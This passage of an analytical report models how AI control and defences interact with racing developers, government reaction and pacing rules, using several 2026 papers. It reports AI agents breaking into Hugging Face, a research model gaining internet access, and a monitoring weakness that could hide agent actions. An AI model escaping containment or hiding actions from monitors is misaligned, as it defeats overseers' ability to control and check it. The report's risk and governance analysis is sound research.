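| A quarter of the hazard remains | 65% | 43% | 24% |
| State hazard continues in full | 21% | 70% | 24% |

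An analyst who assumed that danger ends with the takeoff would report a fall in risk from 75 to 24 percent. If the state hazard continues in full after the takeoff but the defences do not, risk falls only to 70 percent. Even perfect defences during the takeoff would lower it only to about 69 percent.

Because of the rescaling, these versions move danger to a later date without increasing the total risk. If the takeoff alone carries a 75 percent risk and the later hazard is added to it, the total is about 84 percent when the state hazard drops sharply and over 99.9 percent when it continues in full. Even these versions leave out part of Wentworth's concern, the step hazard from building a superintelligence after the takeoff, because capability stops rising when the takeoff ends.

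Gan finds that some rules reduce risk much more when danger continues after the takeoff. His hazard ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points if danger ends with the takeoff, and by 52.3 points if the state hazard continues in full. For a rule that makes developers use older models for capability research, the reduction rises from 6.8 points to 29.8. Both rules delay development mostly near the end, and the safety knowledge gained then protects people throughout the period afterwards. The reduction from a year-long pause that shifts research effort to safety rises only from 54.8 points to 55.5, because the pause already builds that knowledge early.

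Research by controlled systems could have the same lasting effect. In the earlier case, where the state hazard continues in full and the defences end with the takeoff, the total risk is 70 percent. It falls to about 46 percent if controlled systems also do enough checked research by the end of the takeoff to halve all later hazard. Making the containment itself perfect would reduce the risk far less.

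A regulator who looks only at near-term risk would miss most of this benefit. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem in its proposal to cap each company's monthly risk. A well-run cap would give companies a reason to keep near-term risk low, but might not give them enough reason to do safety research whose benefits come later.

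## Allowing for how developers and governments react

Every estimate so far has held the speed of development fixed while the defences changed. That is reasonable for engineers testing a monitor, but in a race model developers choose their speed, partly based on the danger. If defences make an advance less dangerous, a company may advance faster. Governments react too, since they are more likely to restrain an industry after something has gone wrong. An analyst who leaves out these responses may misjudge how much the defences reduce risk and, in some models, whether they reduce or increase it.

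### How a lower hazard can end restraint

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would hold back without a government telling them to. In their model, the safety threshold rises at speed g, and there is a hazard only when the frontier is above the threshold. The firms either race, always developing at full speed, or pace, in which case the leader lets its rival catch up and both then advance at speed g, exactly on the threshold.

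A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at rate β (beta) with its rival's, where α is larger. If both race, profits therefore grow by α - β a year. The simplest case has a constant hazard λ above the threshold and two firms that start level on it. A profit stream that starts at 1, grows at rate a and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r - a), and a constant chance of losing everything works like extra discounting:

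value of pacing = 1 / (r - g(α - β))

value of racing = 1 / (r - (α - β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to:

λ ≥ (1 - g)(α - β)

The left side is the hazard that racing adds each year, and the right side is the profit growth that firms give up by pacing. Permanent pacing is impossible below this cutoff, because either firm can secure at least the value of racing by going at full speed, whatever the other does.

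Racing by everyone stops being an equilibrium when λ exceeds a separate, higher cutoff of (1 - g)α. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the firm briefly slows to the speed of the threshold, it avoids hazard at rate λ but loses capability at rate 1 - g, which reduces its profit growth by (1 - g)α. When λ is above the cutoff, the firm does better by slowing down, even against this rival.

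The table uses illustrative yearly values of g = 0.5, α = 0.10 and β = 0.06.

| Hazard above the threshold | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Yes | No |
| 2% to 5% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% a year | No | Yes |

Suppose the firms are pacing, the hazard above the threshold is 3 percent a year, and new defences cut it to 1.5 percent. Pacing is then no longer an equilibrium, so the firms race. Thirty years of racing carries a 36 percent risk of disaster, whereas pacing along the threshold carried none.

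The change from pacing to racing is rational for the firms because, with a discount rate of 5 percent, it raises each firm's value from 33 to 40 times its current yearly profit. In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to everyone else.

The example assumes that the firms were pacing before the defences were added, although at 3 percent they might equally have been racing. If they were racing, the risk over 30 years was 59 percent, and the defences cut it to 36 percent. For an analyst unsure whether the firms were pacing or racing, the defences raise the expected risk only if the chance of pacing was above about 39 percent.

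Another assumption is that the firms race without a break for 30 years. Fudenberg and Koh show that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome at low hazard if firms discount the future heavily enough. The firms in this example don't discount it that heavily, so they might follow another pattern, such as taking turns to advance.

Smaller cuts in the hazard can weaken pacing without ending it. Firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and they are still exposed to the hazard during the pause. At a hazard of 3 percent, a pause of up to 6.4 years is worth more to them than racing. At 2.5 percent, that limit falls to 3.6 years.

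Secrecy also matters more. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys the system, so a firm can build a lead before anyone responds. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing in the same example can survive a lag of about 12 years at a hazard of 3 percent, but only about one year at 2.1 percent. They suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work could shorten the lag. The people who check a company's defences could then also help sustain pacing.

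### Whether the result applies to control

Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss AI control, so applying their result to it is an inference. Even the direction of the inferred effect depends on how the analyst represents the defences.

If defences multiply the hazard by m, they make pacing harder to sustain, as above. If they raise the safety threshold once, by one unit, neither cutoff changes. Racing firms gain on the threshold by half a unit a year, so they can race for two years without danger and then return to pacing. If defences make the threshold rise faster, as controlled AI systems that do useful safety research might, they favour pacing. In the example, defences that halved the hazard and also raised g, the threshold's yearly rise, from 0.5 to 0.625 would lower the cutoff to 1.5 percent, and pacing would remain sustainable.

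The inference that defences could end pacing also needs several other assumptions:

- The firms would otherwise be pacing, at or near the threshold.
- They know how far the defences reduce the hazard.
- The protection lasts, works at any distance above the threshold, and costs neither speed nor profit.
- The firms care only about profits, and no government limits their speed.
- There are two firms, and neither is too far ahead to make waiting worthwhile.

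The second assumption is probably the most important in practice. Executives decide how fast to go based on what they believe the hazard is, but the risk depends on the actual hazard. If they believe that defences have cut the hazard to 1.5 percent when it is still 3 percent, they start racing and the risk over 30 years is 59 percent. In this example, overrated defences are therefore worse than none. Executives who already thought the hazard was 1 percent would have been racing anyway, so effective defences would reduce the risk.

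### Firms that stop for good

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh make two different assumptions. The first is that the danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. In this report's terms, all of the hazard is step hazard. The second is that a firm that has stopped can never start again.

Lower hazard then has a more gradual effect. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm with no active competition would stop. The upper limit is where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from advancing further while level with a rival. A lower hazard raises both limits.

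In one of the paper's numerical examples, the gain from advancing is 0.8, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The upper limit comes after 3.5 units of time, with a cumulative hazard of 1.5 and a 78 percent probability of disaster. Suppose defences halve the hazard throughout and the firms go to the upper limit in both cases. They then stop after 5.2 units of time, with a cumulative hazard of 1.75 and an 83 percent probability of disaster. The firms stop at the same level of hazard as before but take longer to reach it, so they build up more risk.

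If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race for ever, even though they would have stopped if each could see the other. When firms also have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In both papers, defences can lead firms to take more risk, but only the September paper has a pacing equilibrium that a small further cut in hazard can remove.

### A contest among three laboratories

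Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates the size of the response. He extends his takeoff model to three laboratories, each of which chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving one year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

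In Gan's model, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Discounting accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the prize. A rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory removes the last two parts, because no laboratory gets ahead and all the hazard is counted.

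When laboratories race, the outcome is the same as in the earlier full-speed scenario, with an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months.

The 18-month figure is an input, because Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until racing laboratories choose a 50 percent share. The 69-month figure comes from a rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves almost no computing power for capability research. The rule does not account for customers or foreign rivals. If it can delay completion by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

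Gan also tests what happens if every laboratory has to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research instead of 5 percent.

| Share for safety research | Probability when racing | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Both figures for the common rule are correct. The 5.8 percent figure is the effect of limiting speed alone, with safety research at its usual level. The 4.1 percent figure also includes the larger safety share, so it can be compared with 53.6 percent but not with 75 percent.

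Racing laboratories respond to the larger safety share by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. Gan's equations imply that the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent if speed had not changed, so the response cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

Control can have the same effect. If defences halve the whole hazard in Gan's model and use no computing power, a month of delay removes only half as much hazard as before. The reward for arriving early is unchanged, so laboratories raise their research share to the highest level the model allows. The rows for halved hazard are illustrations based on his results.

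| Case | Research share | Takeoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, no added defences | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard halved, speed unchanged | 50% | 18 months | 50% |
| Hazard halved, laboratories respond | 95% | 14.6 months | 57% |
| Two laboratories, no added defences | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Hazard halved, speed unchanged | 11% | 27.7 months | 31% |
| Hazard halved, laboratories respond | 95% | 14.6 months | 57% |

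With three laboratories, the defences still reduce risk, although the laboratories' response cancels more than a quarter of the reduction. With two, the defences make the outcome slightly worse, because two laboratories were holding back much more beforehand and so have more room to speed up. Defences are therefore most likely to backfire where fear of catastrophe was already restraining developers.

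The response is probably too strong in this illustration. The laboratories' payoffs do not include customer revenue, so nothing stops them from moving all their remaining computing power into research. Real companies need customers to pay for that computing power. Gan also fixes each research share for the whole takeoff, which prevents laboratories from reacting to a rival's lead or to a warning.

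A laboratory acting alone achieves fairly little in this contest. If it adopts the share that the common rule would set, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls to 57 percent. This fall is 27 percent of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds everyone.

### The White House Accord

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promises internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

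Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could lead companies to do more safety research, but even a large increase achieves little while racing continues, as the 53.6 percent in the first table shows. If audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the gain in the cases Gan tests. Making the four promises legally binding would still let each company set its own speed.

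This reading is convincing as an account of the accord's text. But Gan acknowledges that his model does not represent monitoring, so 53.6 percent is not a limit on what better containment could achieve. The model also leaves out the possibility that an audit could change someone's mind. An auditor who found a serious problem might persuade a board to pause or a government to legislate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, auditors could also help by revealing hidden progress to rivals. But the accord does not require anyone to publish audit results, which makes both effects less likely.

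### Incidents that lead governments to act

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, Jan Kulveit (2025) raises a different concern. If alignment is going badly, misaligned systems might cause moderate incidents before any could cause a catastrophe. These incidents could serve as warnings that frighten governments and companies into acting. Control may prevent these incidents but be too weak to prevent the catastrophe.

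The usual reply is that control also produces warnings. A monitor that blocks a harmful attempt can also record what the system did, and developers can show that record to regulators without anyone having been hurt. A developer without monitoring might see only unexplained damage, or nothing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 percent chance of a moderate incident and that half of such incidents lead governments to act. Government action lowers the later risk of catastrophe from 40 to 15 percent. Control lowers the chance of an incident to 20 percent and reduces the later risk by a tenth, whether or not governments act.

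| Case | Chance that governments act | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 30% | 32.5% |
| Control, and blocked attempts lead to no action | 10% | 33.8% |
| Control, and a quarter of blocked attempts lead to action | 20% | 31.5% |

Control does harm in the second row because the lost warnings matter more than the small reduction in later risk. It would help overall if a blocked attempt had more than about a 14 percent chance of leading to action, compared with 50 percent for an incident that does damage. Even if blocked attempts persuaded nobody, control would help if it reduced the later risk by more than about 13 percent, rather than 10 percent.

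The dispute therefore depends on how well control works against the most dangerous systems, and on whether people take a prevented disaster seriously. Kulveit's concern is strongest for defences that stop weak systems but fail against strong ones. It is also stronger when a company keeps its records private, since governments can't respond to an attempt they never hear about. Requiring companies to report blocked attempts would preserve many of the warnings without allowing the damage.

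### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 partially test how developers and governments react to incidents. AI agents caused several moderate incidents that year, and companies and governments made decisions about the speed of AI development soon afterwards. The order of events shows which incidents each decision could have been a response to.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier development. They date the statement only to July, so it is unclear from their account whether it came before or after the break-in became public. That is not enough evidence to count it as a response to the break-in.

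By mid-August the leading companies seemed to be holding back. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that the companies had not formally agreed to slow down, although the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release.

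Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, and other industry leaders soon supported him. On 20 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, after one of its research models had gained limited internet access. The White House Accord followed on 29 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

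The September pause supports the reply to Kulveit. OpenAI says it contained the incident, so a warning with little reported damage was enough to stop training for a time. A later review also led to repairs without anyone having to suffer harm first. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this.

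But the actions were small compared with the government limits on development in Kulveit's argument. One company paused for 11 days, and the accord contains no such limits. Perhaps only a more damaging incident would have produced them, but nobody can know what would have happened in 2026 if the defences had been weaker.

OpenAI's pause also shows that defences can affect speed. The company stopped training because its containment had failed, and resumed once the containment was repaired. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said its tests had found weaknesses but no easy way for agents to get online without being detected by its monitors. A modeller who treats the pause and the repairs as separate benefits may overcount the total benefit, because better defences would have shortened the pause.

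Anthropic's delay had a similar condition but a different cause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company disclosed it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work, while smaller-scale research continues.

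If Amodei's account is right, companies can hold back before an incident forces them to, which weakens Kulveit's assumption that action depends on damage. Earlier incidents may still have made that decision easier to defend to investors and staff. Money could also have mattered. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's view that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs more than the last.

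On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed a movable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving to the next level of capability, and the first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Monitoring would then directly determine how fast a company could advance. If the hazard doubled from one level to the next, defences that halved it would allow the company to go up one level, which would return the hazard to where it was before the defences were added. This would still be better than advancing without the defences, but an analyst who assumed that capability stayed fixed would overstate the reduction in risk.

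Neither company's restraint is good evidence of a pacing equilibrium. The companies decided separately on the September pause and the November delay, and no binding rule held rivals to the same speed. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI also kept releasing models, including Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November.

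Both companies now want rules that apply to everyone. OpenAI argues that careful companies will otherwise lose to reckless ones. It has also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competitors who agree to slow down could be accused of forming a cartel. Amodei wants Congress to write the limits into law. His proposals include a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors, with limited exceptions for safety work.

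If such a law fixed the waiting period regardless of a company's safeguards, better defences could not let the company move faster during that period, and the earlier estimates, which hold speed fixed, would be roughly right for it. But Amodei would also let regulators extend the period, and he favours barring companies from training or deploying models above set capability levels unless they have suitable safeguards. Under those provisions, speed would still depend on the defences, and an analyst would have to estimate how readily a regulator would accept them.

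## Working out what the defences do to the case for slowing

Slowing down and adding defences both lower the probability of catastrophe, so each changes how much risk the other can remove. Estimating the two benefits separately and adding them will usually overstate the total. The calculations below estimate how much a given delay reduces the risk once defences are in place, leaving out the strategic reactions described earlier.

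### A year's pause, with and without defences

Gan models a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Capability and computing power stand still, safety research continues at its usual rate, and the laboratory then follows the full-speed path a year late. During the pause it keeps its first system in use, at a state hazard that starts at 0.00235 a month. Waiting therefore adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard H. This is very little, because the first system is much less dangerous than the last. A year of research meanwhile leaves 35.6 percent of all later hazard, which cuts the hazard of the climb from 1.386 to 0.493:

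H with the pause = 0.018 + 0.493 = 0.511

The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent, the result to which Gan fits the productivity of research.

Suppose that defences leave a fraction m of all hazard, both during the pause and after it. H is then 1.386 × m without the pause and 0.511 × m with it. The table also shows a much higher starting risk of 99 percent, where H is 4.605. All rows after the first are illustrations.

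| Starting probability | Hazard left by defences | No pause | With the pause | Gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | All | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 75% | Half | 50% | 22.5% | 27.5 points |
| 75% | A tenth | 12.9% | 5.0% | 8 points |
| 99% | All | 99% | 82% | 17 points |
| 99% | Half | 90% | 57% | 33 points |

The pause removes 63 percent of the hazard in every row. At a starting probability of 75 percent, defences reduce the gain from the pause because they leave less hazard for it to remove. At 99 percent, catastrophe remains likely after the pause alone, but defences lower the hazard enough that removing 63 percent of it makes a large difference.

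In this illustration a pause lowers the probability most, by about 35 points, when the probability without it is about 79 percent. Defences that halve the hazard weaken the case for a pause if the starting probability is below about 89 percent and strengthen it above that. Most published estimates are far below 89 percent. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate from the group Samotsvety Forecasting for takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. From that starting probability, a pause would lower the probability by 15 points alone and by 8 with these defences.

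Defences and a pause each reduce the benefit of the other. If the risk starts at 75 percent, defences that halve the hazard lower it by 25 points without a pause and by 17.5 points with one. A pause alone lowers it by 35 points, so the two measures together lower it by 52.5 points, not the 60 that an analyst would get by adding their separate effects.

### Defences that change what a pause achieves

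Defences can make delay more or less useful in several ways that a single constant m does not capture. The next table, also illustrative, compares some of them for a pause at the start of the takeoff.

| Defences | No pause | With the pause | Gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Halve the hazard from the first day | 50% | 22.5% | 27.5 points |
| Halve the hazard, but take 18 months to build | 75% | 24% | 51 points |
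| Remove 80% until capability reaches the midpoint, then fail | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| Halve the hazard and double the speed of safety research during the pause | 50% | 9% | 41 points |

Defences that take time to build can strengthen the case for slowing considerably. If they take 18 months to build, a full-speed takeoff is over before they are ready. With a pause, they are ready six months into the climb in AI capabilities, before most of the danger. The delay then reduces risk both by allowing more safety research and by giving the developer time to build the defences. An analyst who assumes the planned safeguards are in place from the first day will miss this second benefit.

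Defences that stop working after the midpoint hardly change the value of an early pause, because three quarters of the danger comes later, but they change the value of a later pause much more. Without defences, a 12-month pause at the midpoint of the climb lowers the probability by only 8 points, since the system then in use is already fairly dangerous. If defences remove 80 percent of the hazard up to and including the midpoint and none after it, the same pause lowers the probability from 67 to about 40 percent, because the laboratory can do a year of research while its defences still work. How m declines therefore affects when to slow down as well as how much risk remains.

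The last row of the table covers the case where controlled AI systems speed up safety research. With the hazard halved, research during the pause would have to go about 1.45 times as fast as usual for the pause to gain 35 points again. Defences that speed up research this much leave the case for slowing as strong as it was without them, provided people can check the results.

Making the wait itself safer does little for an early pause, where waiting adds only 0.018 to H. Perfect protection during that year would lower the probability from 40 to 39 percent. Late in the takeoff it can decide whether a pause helps at all. Gan calculates the value of a month's delay as:

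value of a month = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead - hazard of standing still

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard saved. It falls as the takeoff proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9, when the system in use is very dangerous and research has less future hazard to reduce. Defences that scale all hazard equally do not change that month, because they shrink both terms by the same proportion.

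Defences that work better during a pause than during development change the case for slowing. In Gan's equations, a one-year pause by a laboratory at month 17 raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 90 percent. If defences remove nine tenths of the hazard during the pause only, the probability falls to about 67 percent. If they remove about 69 percent of that hazard, the probability stays at 75 percent. Containment could plausibly work better in a pause, since developers can fit their monitors to one unchanging system and restrict its use. But they would have to test this on a system as capable as the paused one, and the systems available early in the takeoff would be a poor guide.

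### Meeting a ceiling before a deadline

Gan's hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month, and his deadline, a 12-month delay, allows 30 months for the whole takeoff. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard alone would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. It would have to be halved about 5.8 times to come under the ceiling.

Even if a laboratory devoted all of its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. That fits into 30 months, but it leaves no computing power for development, and a laboratory that did both would need longer.

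Defences reduce the number of halvings needed from research, as the table shows for different values of m at the final capability. In the productivity columns, 1 is the value Gan fits. The last column also assumes that the defences are at least this good at every earlier stage and affect step hazard equally.

| Hazard left at the final capability | Halvings still needed | Minimum months of research | No strategy works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
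|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 17.2 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Half | 4.8 | 14.2 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| A fifth | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| A tenth | 2.5 | 7.4 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Gan's learn-then-replay strategy, described earlier, is a year of safety research followed by the full-speed path. Without added defences, it leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe at the lowest productivity at which it meets the ceiling, and 2 percent at the fitted value.

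Customers receive nothing for 30 months under this strategy, a loss Gan estimates at 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If a regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces the loss to 4.1 percent but leaves more risk, about 8 percent.

The clearest case of defences replacing delay is the one in which they leave a fifth of the hazard. Research at the fitted productivity could then meet the ceiling without any delay. The laboratory would keep half of its computing power on capability research, put about 46 percent into safety and leave 4 percent for customers.

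The minimum number of months depends only on the defences at the final capability. Safeguards that work on every earlier system but fail on the last one do not reduce the 17.2 months at all. A regulator who shortened the permitted delay because of early tests would be relying on a value of m that nobody had measured.

### Ways of slowing down

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to pace its frontier companies. The proposals differ in when they cause delay and in whether a company's defences affect how fast it may go.

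| Option | Example | When most of the delay comes | Do better defences allow more speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Whenever the pause starts | No |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Early | No |
| Older models for AI research | Only models trained at least nine months ago | Late | No |
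| Cap on assessed risk | 1% a month for each company | When assessed risk is high | Yes |

The group would introduce these roughly in order, choosing either the minimum shares or the older-models rule. It regards the pause as a stopgap because a government could impose it with very little preparation. It considers the risk cap the best option if done well, because the cap rewards anything that lowers risk, not only slowing down. But the cap also depends most on assessors' judgement. Companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish one company.

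A constant limit on research computing power gains most of its time while AI capability is low. The AI Futures Project thinks a month gained later should be more valuable, because later systems are more dangerous to rush and can do more useful work on alignment and governance.

Gan's results point the other way in most cases. When safety research is equally productive throughout and its results last, an earlier month of delay protects more of the climb and adds less exposure. He also tests the rules under ten assumptions about safety research and the danger that follows the takeoff. Across these versions, minimum shares lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a hazard ceiling, which causes delay mainly near the end, ranges from a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74, and that of the older-models rule from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36.

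Slowing late works well in Gan's model if more capable systems make safety research much more productive, or if danger continues after the takeoff. Defences are another reason to slow late, as the pause at month 17 showed. The AI Futures Project's preference for slowing late therefore makes most sense for developers who can safely hold a very capable system while they study it. If they cannot, slowing late mostly keeps a dangerous system in use for longer.

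The group's more concrete proposal came in November. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) asks companies to disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the disclosures, with a limit on capability research to follow. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 64 percent of computing power to about 20 percent, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for safeguard classifiers, which screen for misuse, rises from 4 to 11 percent. The limit would then add some protection, mainly against misuse, as well as delay.

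They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Gan's pause also lasts a year and leaves a 40 percent probability. His 35-point gain does not necessarily carry over to the cap, because the value of a year's delay depends on how far AI has progressed when it begins and what people do with the time.

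The cap would also slow progress less than its size suggests. In Gan's equations, quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress. Cutting the research share of computing power from 50 to 15 percent would therefore lengthen an 18-month takeoff to only about 25 months.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs verified disclosures of how companies use their computing power, including rules that do not mention computing power. Without them, a company could do whatever the rule forbids on machines that nobody watches. Monitoring and containment would have the same weakness, because they cover only the computing power they run on. Verified disclosures could help an analyst estimate how much computing power these safeguards cover, whether or not a government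 slows development.

The auditing still has to be accurate. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a determined company could get around their basic method, but claim that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company under a 15 percent cap might use 21 percent. On Gan's assumptions, its research would then be about 18 percent faster, which would weaken the rule but not defeat it.

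### The costs of delay

The simplest objection is that slowing down prolongs exposure to danger. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the older-models rule raises it by 16.8. He credits this accounting of state and step hazard to the 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper.

A pause has a different effect because computing power can keep growing while a laboratory waits. If safety research is useless and computing power keeps growing, a 12-month pause at the start first adds 0.028 to H, then lowers it by 0.201 because the laboratory passes through the dangerous later levels faster. The probability falls by 4.7 percentage points. A 12-month pause that starts at month 12.8 or later raises risk instead.

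The early gain depends on the assumption that haste does not in itself make a step more dangerous. If it does, the rush after a pause could make matters worse. Gan notes that Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists this build-up of unused computing power, or overhang, among the ways a pause can backfire. Defences can help here only if they keep working during the rush.

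Delay also postpones AI's potential benefits, which the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, lists as faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. The institute would slow automated AI research only if that research crossed a threshold for severe risk. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing exceed its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much existential risk people should accept in return for growth, and how much they should spend to reduce it.

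Defences affect this comparison because most of these benefits arrive only if there is no catastrophe. Suppose a year's delay costs a fixed share of the value of a good future, and the alternative is worth nothing. The pause is then worthwhile if that share is below:

1 - e^(-reduction in H)

With a starting probability of 75 percent, the limit is 58 percent without defences, 35 percent if defences halve the hazard and 8 percent if they cut it to a tenth. A year of delay probably takes away much less than 8 percent of a long future, but an old or ill person could easily lose more than that share of what they hope to gain.

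By this measure, defences weaken the case for delay even when catastrophe is almost certain. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 99 percent, defences that halve the hazard lower the limit from 95 to 77 percent, although they raise the pause's gain from 17 to 33 percentage points. The gain suits costs that people pay whatever happens later, such as auditing or revenue lost during the pause, while the limit suits delays to benefits that people will receive only if there is no catastrophe. An analyst who says that defences "strengthen the case for slowing" should state which kind of cost they mean.

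The most common political objection to slowing concerns rivals. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a halt, arguing that stopping and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, while choosing the speed of development does not. How much worse the position would be depends on how much the rival relies on the leader.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the US, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of US models, published ideas and stolen secrets, so slower American progress would leave them with less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

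*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a follower catches up with a leader that stops. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a follower six months behind would need 12 months. That estimate implies that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's work. Progress from this source disappears as the gap closes, so the follower slows down as it catches up.

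The choice of rule matters more when the follower keeps racing. If both countries race, Gan puts the global probability of catastrophe at 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with more safety research, lowers it to 29 percent, and minimum shares that leave 5 percent for capability research lower it to 41 percent. A hazard ceiling raises it to 97 percent, and the older-models rule raises it to 87 percent. Both slow the leader late in the race, when the less careful follower can catch up at high capability. These figures rest on the very strong assumption that danger ends in both countries once either finishes, which probably makes a pause by one country look more effective than it would be.

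Defences in the leading country do not protect against the follower's systems. In one of Gan's cases, the leader limits capability research to 2.5 percent of its computing power, and the global probability is 57 percent, with 24 points from the leader and 33 from the follower. If defences halved only the leader's hazard, the total would be roughly 49 percent. If both countries adopted them, it would be about 34 percent. Sharing a safeguard with a rival may therefore reduce risk more than improving it at home.

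Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the argument from rivalry more directly in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing greatly increases catastrophic risk and makes safety research less likely to succeed, while winning may not give the winner complete control over the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, is a safer way to get most of what supporters of racing want. Their reply is strongest against the claim that a country must race whatever the danger, but it still depends on an agreement that each side can check.

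### Agreements while computing power grows

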